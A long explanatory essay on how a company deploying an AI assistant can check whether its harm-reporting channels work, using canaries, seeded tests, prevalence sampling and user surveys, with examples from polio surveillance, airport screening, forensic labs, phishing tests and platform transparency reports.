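A canary in English doesn't show that the software works in Polish. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. Canaries also can't measure what share of harmful replies the software catches, because each is one easy case. Measuring that share takes a larger set of realistic cases.

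### How long can a channel stay silent by chance?

Without canaries, a company can still ask whether a silence is too long to be natural. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of receiving none in a given period is

**chance of no reports = e^(−expected reports)**

where *e* is about 2.718. The invented company normally gets 100 complaints in a 30-day month, or 3.3 a day. The chance that a particular day brings none is about 3.6%, and the chance for two particular days in a row is about 0.13%.

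With a 3.6% chance of silence on any given day, the company should expect about one silent day in a 30-day month. A two-day silence would occur by chance roughly once every two years. That is rare enough to justify testing the form, which takes a few minutes, but not rare enough to conclude that the form is broken.

The wait grows quickly as reports become rarer. The table shows how long a silence must last before its probability drops to 5% and to 0.1%.

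| Normal number of reports | Silence with a 5% chance | Silence with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a month | 22 hours | 2 days |
| 10 a month | 9 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 a month | 3 months | 7 months |

The company receives ten reports a month by phone, so the phone line could be down for a week before anyone had much reason to worry. For serious incidents that normally produce one report a month, even a working channel has a 5% chance of receiving none for three months. Canaries are most useful for these rare reports because they can reveal a broken channel within a day.

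Real complaints are less regular than the formula assumes. If customers usually send only one complaint on a Sunday, the chance of a silent Sunday is 37% rather than 3.6%, so the company should use the normal rate for each day of the week. The method also does not help detect the fault in the invented case, because a form that loses two in five complaints still delivers about two a day and will rarely be silent for long.

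### Zero reports and the paralysis that should always be there

Clinics that have seen no acute flaccid paralysis still send a "zero report", which works like a heartbeat because health officials can notice when one is missing. Guidance from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2026), the international partnership against polio, sets targets of at least 80% of sites sending their weekly report and at least 80% sending it on time. Unlike a computer signal, the reports also remind staff to keep looking for a rare condition.

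But a clinic can write "zero" without looking, so the programme also uses a check that is harder to satisfy. Sudden limb weakness has causes other than polio, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and these continue to occur where polio has disappeared. Doctors in every country should therefore find at least one case of non-polio paralysis each year per 100,000 children under 15. The minimum is two in countries at risk and in several world regions, and three where polio is endemic or an outbreak is under way. If a country reports fewer, the programme considers its surveillance too weak to rely on a count of zero polio cases.

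The background rate is a better test than a heartbeat because it depends on real patients. Parents have to bring a child to a clinic, a doctor has to recognise the condition, and someone has to report it. In the invented case, the nearest equivalent would be messages that customers send through the complaint form by mistake, such as questions about opening hours. If these normally number 300 a month and fall to 180 while complaints fall from 100 to 60, a problem with the form probably explains both drops. If they stay at 300, customers can still find and finish the form.

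Polio data for 2023 and 2024 show how useful a background rate can be when reports fall. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of vaccine-derived polio, which occurs when the weakened virus in the oral vaccine spreads among poorly vaccinated people and regains its ability to paralyse. Reported cases fell in both the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Chad.

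| 2023 → 2024 | Reported vaccine-derived cases | Paralysis from other causes, per 100,000 children | Sewage samples with vaccine-derived virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | 226 → 25 | 9.2 → 10.9 | 8% → 0.2% |
| Chad | 55 → 39 | 16.6 → 12.9 | 3% → 19% |

In the Congo, doctors reported more paralysis from other causes while polio cases fell by 89%, so less reporting is unlikely to explain the fall. The sewage samples, which don't depend on doctors, also suggest that the fall was real. In Chad, polio cases fell by 29%, but other paralysis fell by 22%. If that second drop came entirely from weaker detection, and detection of polio weakened equally, actual polio cases fell by only about 9%. The virus also turned up in a much larger share of Chad's sewage samples. Chad's lower case count is therefore poor evidence that less polio was spreading, although the number of samples was small and paralysis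 from other causes may really have become rarer.

Chad's background rate was still more than six times the minimum of two, so checking it only against that minimum would not have revealed the drop. It makes sense to watch the trend as well.

National averages can also hide gaps. Whitmire and colleagues report that in 2024, 25 of the 28 countries at high risk met the targets for both the background rate and stool samples, but only 15 of the 28 met both in at least 80% of their regions. A deployer likewise needs canary results for each language and entry route, because a good average could hide one that has stopped working.

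In small populations, silence may mean little. The polio programme calls a district "silent" if it reported no cases of paralysis over a period, usually six to twelve months or more, in which at least one was expected. When one case is expected, the chance of seeing none is 37%. The programme sensibly responds by reviewing the district's surveillance and searching its health facilities for missed cases. *Updates on the polio surveillance action plan's key performance indicators* (Manyanga, Byabamazima and colleagues, 2025) notes that Seychelles reported no paralysis in 2022 or 2023. The country has only around 25,000 children, so even at a rate of two per 100,000 a year it would expect about one case in two years.

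### What a working channel can still miss

A canary can't show whether customers use the channel. A test program will fill in three extra screens, while many real customers will give up. It will also submit its scheduled complaint about a wrong refund deadline, even if the assistant has become so persuasive that no customer would notice the mistake. In both cases, every canary could arrive while real complaints fell by 40%.

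A channel that recognizes canaries may still miss real incidents, because the canaries are easier to classify. The canary's text states plainly that the assistant gave a wrong answer, whereas a real customer may blame the refund rules. Similarly, flagging software that catches a known-bad output it has caught before may miss new kinds of harmful reply that look different.

A canary may also take a route that real complaints don't. Engineers might send it straight to the database, bypassing a broken report button, or send it from a staff account that the spam filter never blocks. The company can look for such shortcuts by comparing the technical records of canaries with those of real complaints. It could also ask staff from other departments to send some canaries from home on their own phones.

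Whitmire and colleagues acknowledge that countries can meet even the polio programme's more demanding targets and still miss cases. Laboratories sometimes find direct evidence of this in the virus's genes, which change by about 1% a year in the region they compare. When a virus differs by more than 1.5% from every known relative, it has probably spread undetected for about a year and a half. The programme calls it an "orphan" and investigates where surveillance failed.

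The Global Polio Eradication Initiative also tells staff to be suspicious of data that look "too good to be true". If nearly 100% of stool samples were on time, clinics may have left out the late cases or changed the dates. A canary record of 450 out of 450 deserves similar suspicion if real customers say their complaints disappear.

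## How do seeded tests measure the share of problems caught?

A canary shows whether one easy case gets through a channel. A company needs a *seeded test* to measure what share of problems the channel catches. In a seeded test, the company places a set of realistic known problems among ordinary cases.

The idea comes from software testing. In a 1972 report for IBM, Harlan Mills proposed a way to estimate how many faults a program contains, which *Software Quality* summarises. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults, and the others then find as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of the planted faults as of the real ones, then

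**total real faults = real faults found ÷ share of planted faults found**

In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimated total is 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, so about 81 remain. The program also still contains 27 planted faults, which have to be removed.

### Are planted faults as easy to find as real ones?

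Mills's method assumes that testers are as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, and the estimate of how many real faults remain is very sensitive to this assumption. If testers are only 0.8 times as likely to find a real fault, they found 58% of the real faults, and 156 remain instead of 81. If they are 1.2 times as likely, only 31 remain. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) built such a ratio into their estimate, but the analyst has to know the ratio already.

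Andrews (2005) compared planted faults with known real ones in several programs. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to find than real ones, so a test that uses them would probably understate the share of real faults caught. Faults that software made through small automatic changes, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, were about as easy to find as real ones. At airports, seeded tests seem to overstate the share caught.

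### Fake weapons in real suitcases

Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the security officer spots something suspicious, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the fake image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, where 728 officers saw about 1.2 million planted images. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers caught 79% of these items, a lower share than for the planted images. An earlier study found that about a third of such images at one airport looked unrealistic, which may make them easier to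 spot.

Officers who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images are useful for comparing officers. But an officer who spots 90% of them will probably miss more than 10% of real weapons. Even the 79% depends on how well the testers hid the items. The odds of finding an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

If the share of planted items that officers catch differed from the share of real items by a constant amount, the difference would cancel out when the airport compares two periods. But officers caught a growing share of the planted images over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so an officer could see some of them for years.

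Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to overlook things they rarely see, and seeding makes officers see threats more often. At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a fake threat, far more than contain a real one. Airports want this effect because it keeps officers alert. If an AI company stopped adding test cases to its reviewers' queue, the reviewers might become less alert, and the company would no longer have the test results to detect the change.

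The airport's figures don't show how often officers raised false alarms. An officer who rejected every bag would score 100%. The system did count rejected bags without a planted image, but many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

### Mock evidence in a crime laboratory

Crime laboratories test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) described a programme that sends mock evidence through the normal workflow so that analysts can't tell it from real evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 and completed 901 of them. Analysts recognised 51 of the completed samples, about 6%, as tests.

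Recognition at that level inflates the score only slightly. Suppose reviewers catch every test they recognise and 60% of the rest. If they recognise 6% of the tests, their score is 62%. If they recognise half, it is 80%, and the company would badly overestimate the share of real problems they catch. The 51 may be an undercount, because analysts who suspect a test don't have to say so.

The laboratory also included samples without alcohol, which could reveal false positives, unlike the airport's planted images. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 blind cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five known concentrations.

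Scoring is harder when "don't know" is a permitted answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 determinations from 51 blind cases, in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but examiners reported that the evidence was inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Their accuracy on those comparisons was 100% if inconclusive answers are excluded and about 60% if they count as misses. A company whose complaint reviewers can choose "needs more information" has to decide in advance how to score that answer. Otherwise its results could change just because reviewers choose it more often.

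### How many employees report a fake phishing email?

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal passwords. Researchers mostly study who clicks on them, but if staff have a button for reporting suspicious messages, the emails also show how many people notice a problem and report it.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one large company for 15 months, during which each received eight fake emails. They reported 11,035 of the 117,864 emails, or 9.4%. People who used computers throughout the working day reported 22%, while those who mostly used a single specialised program, such as shop staff, reported 8%. Reporting didn't decline over the 15 months. People who were told they had caught a malicious email went on to report more.

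*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at a large American university reported 5.6% of 192,840 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Many probably never saw the message. Recipients opened only 35% of the emails in the campaigns that tracked opening. If that share held throughout, there was about one report for every six emails opened.

Reporting was also concentrated among a few people. Someone who had reported one fake email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. If a channel depends on a few habitual reporters, the number of reports can fall sharply when some of them change jobs.

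The result of such a test depends heavily on which email the employer sends. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten emails to 19,789 hospital employees and measured clicks rather than reports. A fake password notice drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. In *Phishing in Organizations*, reporting ranged from about 6% for one email to 17% for another. An employer that sent an obvious fake one month and a subtle one the next might wrongly conclude that its staff had stopped reporting.

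In two months of the hospital trial, a misconfigured filter also quarantined nearly all the fake emails meant for one group. Ho and colleagues excluded the affected data. If they had been measuring reports without checking delivery, those employees would have seemed to ignore emails they never received.

### Why a company can't seed its customers

These phishing tests cover noticing and reporting, the two stages that depend on the person who encounters the problem. They are possible because a fake email is little trouble for the recipient and employees can know in general that the tests happen.

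The company in the invented case can't do the same with its customers. It would have to give people wrong answers about refunds and wait to see who complained, and some would lose money. If it corrected each answer before anyone lost money, customers would have much less reason to complain, so the test would not measure how they respond to real harm.

Hired testers don't solve the problem, because they already know the answer is wrong and the company pays them to report it. Volunteers who agreed to use a sometimes faulty assistant could show how many errors people notice, but not how many customers would bother to complain about a $40 loss.

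### Reporting to a platform and recording what happens

People outside a company can test its channel too. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of five invented women on X. They reported half through X's copyright form and half through its form for nudity posted without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others during the three weeks the researchers watched.

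This is strong evidence that X treated the two kinds of report differently, although the 50 reports were not independent. X removed all the copyright images of each invented woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only five decisions. Even so, five removals out of five against none out of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Real victims might not have fared as badly. The nudity form, unlike the copyright form, required an official ID, and this requirement may have counted against invented people. The researchers also couldn't see whether the nudity reports were lost, left unread or refused, but a company that tests its own channel can check each stage.

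The result may also be out of date. Since 19 May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report (Hindi 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). Repeating the audit would show whether the nudity form now works.

European regulators use a related method. Under a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, non-profit and public organisations flag posts they consider illegal and record how the platforms respond. In the November and December 2025 exercise, 41 organisations sent 3,356 notices, and platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

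These posts are real, so nobody has to publish anything harmful, but people can disagree about whether a post is illegal. TikTok received 362 notices, but only 241 counted as valid. Many of the errors across platforms occurred because the organisations used the wrong reporting channel, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). These errors make the removal rates less reliable, but they also show that even specialist organisations choose the wrong form, so ordinary users probably do too.

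The share of content removed also depends on who reports it. TikTok removed 83.8% of the content reported through channels reserved for designated organisations and 67.7% of that reported through ordinary channels. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, a summary by a network of groups that monitor online hate, describes a separate test with a wider gap. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content reported through expert channels, but Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content reported through its ordinary channel. TikTok assessed notices within about half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, a much worse result than in the official exercise. The testers may have flagged different material or applied a different standard of illegality.

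Platforms may also try harder when they know a test is under way. The companies had agreed to take part in the official exercise, which lasts at most six weeks. EUbusiness reports that during an earlier round, an EU-funded project ran a very similar test outside the official period and found lower removal rates at some companies. Differences between the posts used in the two tests could explain part of that gap, but an organisation that wants to know how its channel normally works should not announce test dates.

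### Seeding each stage for an AI system

The company in the invented case could plant different things at different points in its channel.

| Stage | What the company plants | When it counts as caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging software | Harmful replies in conversations that no customer sees | The software flags the reply |
| Human reviewers | Valid and invalid complaints with agreed verdicts, reworded so that nobody recognises them | The reviewer accepts the valid ones and rejects the invalid ones |
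| Complaint intake | Test complaints through the app, the website and the phone line | The complaint reaches the reviewers' queue |

The flagging software's score depends largely on which harmful replies the company seeds. Replies that the software flagged in the past are good enough for a canary, but they would inflate the score here. The company should use harmful replies found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or expert testing.

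Seeds also become outdated as people find new ways to misuse the assistant and new models make new kinds of mistake. Suppose the software catches 57 of 60 harmful replies from last year but only 30 of 60 that the company discovered this month. Testing with only the old set would suggest that the software still worked well. The company needs the old set to check whether the software has changed and the recent set to check whether it catches current kinds of harm. The company should also keep both sets out of the software's training data, or the software may learn to recognise those particular replies.

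False alarms can make the number of flags fall even when the amount of harm and the share caught stay the same. Suppose the assistant gives one reply in each of its 1,000,000 conversations, of which 2,000 are harmful, and the software catches 80% of those. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless replies, it produces about 2,600 flags a month. If an update cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.02%, the total drops to about 1,800. The company can correct for this with

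**harmful replies = (flags − false-alarm rate × all replies) ÷ (share caught − false-alarm rate)**

After the update, this gives (1,800 − 200) / 0.7998, or about 2,000 harmful replies, as before.

Having people check a sample of the real flags is a more efficient way to measure such a low false-alarm rate than planting harmless replies. If the software flagged none of 60 planted replies, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a month. Harmless cases are more useful for testing the reviewers, because without them a reviewer who accepts every complaint would get a perfect score.

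Reviewers' workload limits how many tests the company can run. Its reviewers receive 200 complaints in the first month, so 60 valid and 60 invalid test complaints would increase their work by 60%. The company could instead send 20 tests a month for six months, but would then take much longer to notice that reviewers had become stricter.

### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose the company sends 60 test complaints through its intake each month, and in the first month all 60 arrive. That doesn't prove that every real complaint arrives. If the true share were 95%, all 60 would still get through about one time in twenty. When all *n* seeds get through, the lowest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

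**lower bound = 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 3/n**

If the reporting channel catches all 60 of 60 seeded problems, the lower bound on the share it catches is about 95%. The bound is 86% for 20 out of 20 and 99% for 300 out of 300.

In the second month of the invented case, only 36 of the 60 test complaints arrive. If real complaints had the same chance of arriving, and reviewers accepted the same share as before, the company can correct its count:

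**corrected complaints = complaints counted ÷ share of test complaints that arrive = 60 / 0.6 = 100**

That equals the first month's count, so the lost complaints are enough to explain the whole fall. But 36 out of 60 is an imprecise measurement. The 95% interval for the share that arrives is 47% to 71%, which gives 84 to 127 corrected complaints. The number of real complaints also varies by chance, which widens the range to about 72 to 139. Harm may therefore have fallen or risen noticeably while the form was losing complaints. Sending 240 tests would narrow the 84–127 range to 91–112, but it would not reduce the chance variation in the complaints themselves.

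The tests also need to be split across channels in the same proportions as the real complaints. In the first month, half of the complaints came through the app, 40% through the website and 10% by phone, so the company should send 30 of its 60 tests through the app, 24 through the website and 6 by phone. Suppose it sends one app test a day and the app's form breaks on the ninth day, so only the first eight arrive. If 22 website tests and all six phone tests also arrive, the company receives 36 of the 60.

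If the company had instead sent 20 tests by each route, about 5, 18 and 20 would have arrived, or 43 in total. The corrected count would be 84, and the managers might wrongly credit the assistant with a 16% improvement. They could avoid this by correcting each route's count separately. The timing of the tests matters for the same reason. If the company had started testing only on the twentieth day, no app test would have arrived, although the form had worked for the first eight days.

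A fault that blocks a whole route also violates the interval's assumption that the tests are independent. Thirty tests of one broken app provide much less information than 30 tests of separate faults, just as X's 25 removals may have come from only five decisions.

### Consent, and keeping tests inside the company

Employees in the two phishing trials knew that their employers might send fake emails, but not when. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the company neither asked for informed consent nor told everyone afterwards which messages had been fake. The company cancelled a ninth email, which imitated a fraudster posing as the chief executive, because it caused internal confusion. Realistic tests can waste people's time and damage their trust, so a deployer should tell its reviewers that it plants cases, even if it doesn't say which ones.

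It should also be cautious about judging individual reviewers by their scores. The hospital in Ho and colleagues' trial assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, while some airports reward or penalise officers for how many planted images they find. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, meaning that at least 80% of the variation between officers' scores reflects real differences. At their airport, that took an average of 214 planted images per officer. A reviewer who sees ten test complaints a month would need almost two years to reach 214. Penalties would also give reviewers a reason to learn to recognise the tests.

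Tests can also burden people who never agreed to take part. Li and colleagues chose X rather than Reddit partly because volunteers on Reddit would have had to look at the images. Their 25 copyright reports added about 0.017% to the number that X handles in a year. A deployer that plants disturbing material in a review queue also burdens its staff, so it should plant no more than the measurement needs. Possessing child abuse images is illegal in the United States, so a company has to test that part of its channel with harmless substitutes.

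The worst mistake would be to let a seeded case reach anyone outside the company. A reviewer who believes a seeded complaint about a serious injury may report it to a regulator, and one who believes a seeded suicide threat may call the police. The private list that identifies canaries can prevent this too, if it includes the seeded cases.

Staff who see many tests may also mistake a real, alarming case for a test and ignore it. Reviewers should therefore treat every case as real until the system identifies it as a test. If the list of tests might be wrong, for instance because a real complaint has received a test's number, a second person should check the case before the system closes it.

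## What do random samples and user surveys show that complaints do not?

Canaries and seeded tests measure the reporting channel. A company can also measure the harm itself, without relying on the channel, by drawing conversations at random, whether or not anyone flagged them or complained, and having someone grade each one as harmful or harmless. The share graded harmful estimates the harm rate. Such a *prevalence sample* works like the record reviews in the hospital audits.

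If the company in the invented case found harm in about 0.2% of conversations in both months, the managers could conclude that complaints fell because the channel caught less of the harm. If the share fell from 0.2% to 0.12%, the assistant probably improved.

### Figures that platforms already publish

Social media companies measure rule-breaking content by sampling. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes how the company labels a sample of content to estimate how much of it should not be there. The company counts views rather than posts, because hate speech seen a million times is far worse than hate speech seen ten times. Facebook (2019) compares the method to testing air for pollutants and prefers it because it includes content that nobody detected or reported.

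YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024.

These rates don't depend on anyone complaining, but they can shift when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on gambling videos slightly raised the rate in 2025. Grading the old sample again under the new definition fixes this, as it does when the rule for counting complaints changes.

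Pinterest found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of policy-violating content and confirmed user reports across its policies (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The paper doesn't give the correlation figure, but the finding fits the hospital audits.

### How many conversations does it take?

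Random sampling is expensive when harm is rare. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed in each month is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two harm rates. The 1.96 sets the usual one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To tell 0.2% from 0.12%, the invented company needs about 39,000 conversations from each month. It should expect to find 78 harmful ones in the first month and 47 in the second. If a person needs two minutes per conversation, each month's sample takes 1,300 hours, or about eight full-time staff.

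*Stratified sampling* reduces the number of conversations that people must review. Software sorts all conversations by risk, and the company samples more heavily from the risky groups, then weights each group's result by its share of all conversations. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned, reports that YouTube does this with five groups and about 4,000 views a day. In Barnett's example, where 0.2% of views break the rules, the estimate is typically off by 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be as accurate. Barnett approved the statistics but did not evaluate the sorting software or the quality of the graders.

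Suppose the invented company's software can pick out a tenth of conversations that contains 80% of the harmful ones. The company then does best to take about 40% of its sample from that tenth, and it needs to sample only about 19,500 conversations a month. Of these, 11,700 come from the other nine tenths, and the company should expect about five of them to be harmful. Each of the five represents 77 harmful conversations in the whole month, or about 400 in total that the software rated as low-risk. The company would miss those 400 if it checked only the conversations its software flagged.

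The software only affects which outputs are sampled, so its risk scores don't need to be accurate. Dobi and colleagues point out that if the scores get worse, the margin of error grows, but the weighting still keeps the estimate right on average. A count of flagged outputs, by contrast, falls whenever the software starts missing outputs it should flag.

### Graders that make more mistakes than the assistant

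A language model can do most of the grading. Dobi and colleagues report that this made Pinterest's labelling more than ten times cheaper. The company now grades between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, which typically lets it detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. People check a random sample of the model's labels, and experts maintain a set of cases with known answers.

The Pinterest model was about as accurate as human reviewers, but overall accuracy is a poor measure when harms are rare. A grader that marked every conversation in the invented case as harmless would be 99.8% accurate. False alarms are a bigger danger, since there are 499 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The table shows the results if a model catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly marks about 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful.

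| Invented month | True harm rate | Harm the model catches | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.50% | 0.68% |
| Second month, assistant 40% safer | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.50% | 0.61% |
| Second month, assistant unchanged, model raises fewer false alarms | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.43% | 0.61% |

A 40% fall in harm looks like an 11% fall, and a tiny change in the model produces the same result even if harm hasn't fallen. The company can subtract false alarms with the correction it uses for flagged replies, but only if it knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it tested the model on 2,000 harmless conversations and got ten false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 0.9%. That range is wider than the harm rate the company is trying to measure.

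A better method is for people to read every conversation the model marks as harmful. In a sample of 39,000, that is about 265 conversations, or nine hours of work. This removes the false alarms but does not find the harmful conversations the model missed. In the first month, about eight of the 38,700 unmarked conversations would be harmful, so spot checks would rarely find one. Adding known harmful conversations to the sample is a better way to check whether the share the model misses has changed.

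Changes in how human reviewers grade content can cause the same confusion. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of nudity on Instagram as 0.06–0.07% in one quarter and 0.09–0.11% in a later one, but attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) also attributes a rise in the figure for violent content on Facebook in 2024 to better training.

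Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. In the report that followed, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the reported prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that helped it remove more of this content. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the new way of measuring. Meta could settle this by grading the same sample with both methods.

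### OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known prevalence figure for an AI product. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) calculated that this is over a million people out of more than 800 million. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages.

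OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. To detect a useful share of them, OpenAI has to tolerate some false alarms. It doesn't publish how often its system raises false alarms or misses real cases, so nobody outside the company can correct the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. It could also miss people, because signs of risk can be "subtle, spread across messages", as OpenAI later wrote.

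The 0.15% figure estimates exposure, meaning how many people raise the subject, and Mengesha and colleagues used it that way in their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations. Estimating harm also requires judging the replies. OpenAI did this and estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by 65% in real use, but it gave no absolute rate. Even experts find these replies difficult to judge. Clinicians who rated replies to people in distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. It is much easier to grade whether an assistant gave the right refund deadline.

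### Asking people what happened to them

A reviewer who reads a conversation can't see what happened afterwards. Governments deal with a similar problem in crime statistics by asking the public. Since the early 1970s, the US National Crime Victimization Survey has asked a large sample of households whether anyone was the victim of a crime and whether they told the police, so it estimates both the amount of crime and the share that victims report.

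A second measure doesn't always settle the matter, but it can at least show analysts a discrepancy that needs explaining. In 2022 the survey's rate of violent crime rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, while the FBI, which counts crimes known to the police, initially announced a fall of 1.7%. Victims reported a slightly smaller share of violent crimes to the police, about 42% instead of 46%, but the number of reported crimes should still have risen by about 30%. The two sources also cover different crimes, since the survey includes minor assaults and leaves out murders.

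In 2021, Instagram surveyed random users about bad experiences in the past seven days, according to internal slides that became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). Each person was asked about five issues from a list of 22, and 51.6% reported experiencing at least one.

Very few of these people reported anything. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook safety director who was then a consultant at Instagram, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the gap in October 2021. In the email, published with Bejar (2023) in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, he wrote that 51% of users had a bad experience, 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. Out of 100,000 users, about 51,000 would have a bad experience in a week, 510 would report it, and ten would get the content removed.

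The 22 issues included app crashes and too many advertisements, which few people would report as abuse, so we can't conclude that Instagram's reports missed 99% of serious harm. Bejar also told the US Senate, in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), that during his earlier job at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not break the company's rules.

The answers about sexual advances are more worrying. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted advances in the past week. Bejar's email had given 24.4%, which shows that surveys need the right denominator as much as complaint counts do. The researchers had first calculated the figure only among teenagers who had had some bad experience. The slides put those teenagers at 54.1% of the age group, so 24.4% of them is about 13% of all users that age.

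### Why Meta's two measures disagree

Meta has objected to the survey results on several grounds. A spokesman said the survey had not precisely defined unwanted advances, according to the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Another result came out in 2026, that about one in five young teenagers had seen unwanted nude images. He pointed out that it came from a survey of users, not a review of posts, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Meta Survey Signals Safety Concerns for Teen Instagram Users* (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in testimony quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

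The point about definitions is accurate, since the survey asked only, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" But the recipient is a better judge than a reviewer with a rulebook of whether an advance was unwanted. Most of these advances (68.6%) came in direct messages, which a sample of public posts would leave out. People do misremember dates, so to limit this error the survey offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", which let people report older experiences without adding to the weekly figure.

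According to Social Media Today, a lawsuit by 33 American states contrasted Meta's claim that 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views contain hate speech with an internal survey in which 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Both figures can be true, and part of the gap arises because one counts views and the other users. If one view in 950 contains hate speech and such views are spread evenly, someone who sees 200 posts in a week has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one that contains it.

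A problem that reaches a fifth of users can therefore look negligible when measured per view. Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* compares this to measuring Mount Everest in light-years, and proposes counting yearly views of hate speech per 100,000 users. Dobi and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of daily users who saw at least one violation. The choice of measure matters for chatbots too, because an error in one reply out of a thousand could affect a large share of the people who use a chatbot every day.

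The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Bejar's example is a comment telling his daughter to "get back to the kitchen", which upset her deeply but didn't come close to breaking the rules. Prevalence can fall to zero while comments like this remain just as common. In his email, Bejar asked what share of bad experiences involved rule-breaking content and wrote that nobody at the company knew. Checking the posts that survey respondents complained about against the rules would have answered his question.

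### What a survey could do for the invented company

A general survey would be a poor way to investigate the fall in complaints. In the first month, customers noticed harm in one conversation out of 1,000. To detect a 40% fall in noticed harm, the company would need about 78,000 completed surveys a month. That is twice the size of the prevalence sample, because noticed harm is half as common as harm overall.

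Contacting the customers whose conversations the graders found harmful would be more useful. The first month's sample contains about 78 of them. The company could ask whether they noticed the error, whether they tried to complain and what happened next. If everyone replied, about 39 would say they noticed the error and eight would say they complained. These numbers are small, but if several people in the second month describe complaints that the company can't find, it will know where to look for a fault in the reporting channel. It could also refund the customers.

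### Dissatisfaction in the conversation logs

Customers often show they are unhappy without rating the answer or filing a complaint. They repeat the question, write that the answer is wrong or ask for a human. A model can search every conversation for these signs, which costs much less than a survey and doesn't depend on the complaint form.

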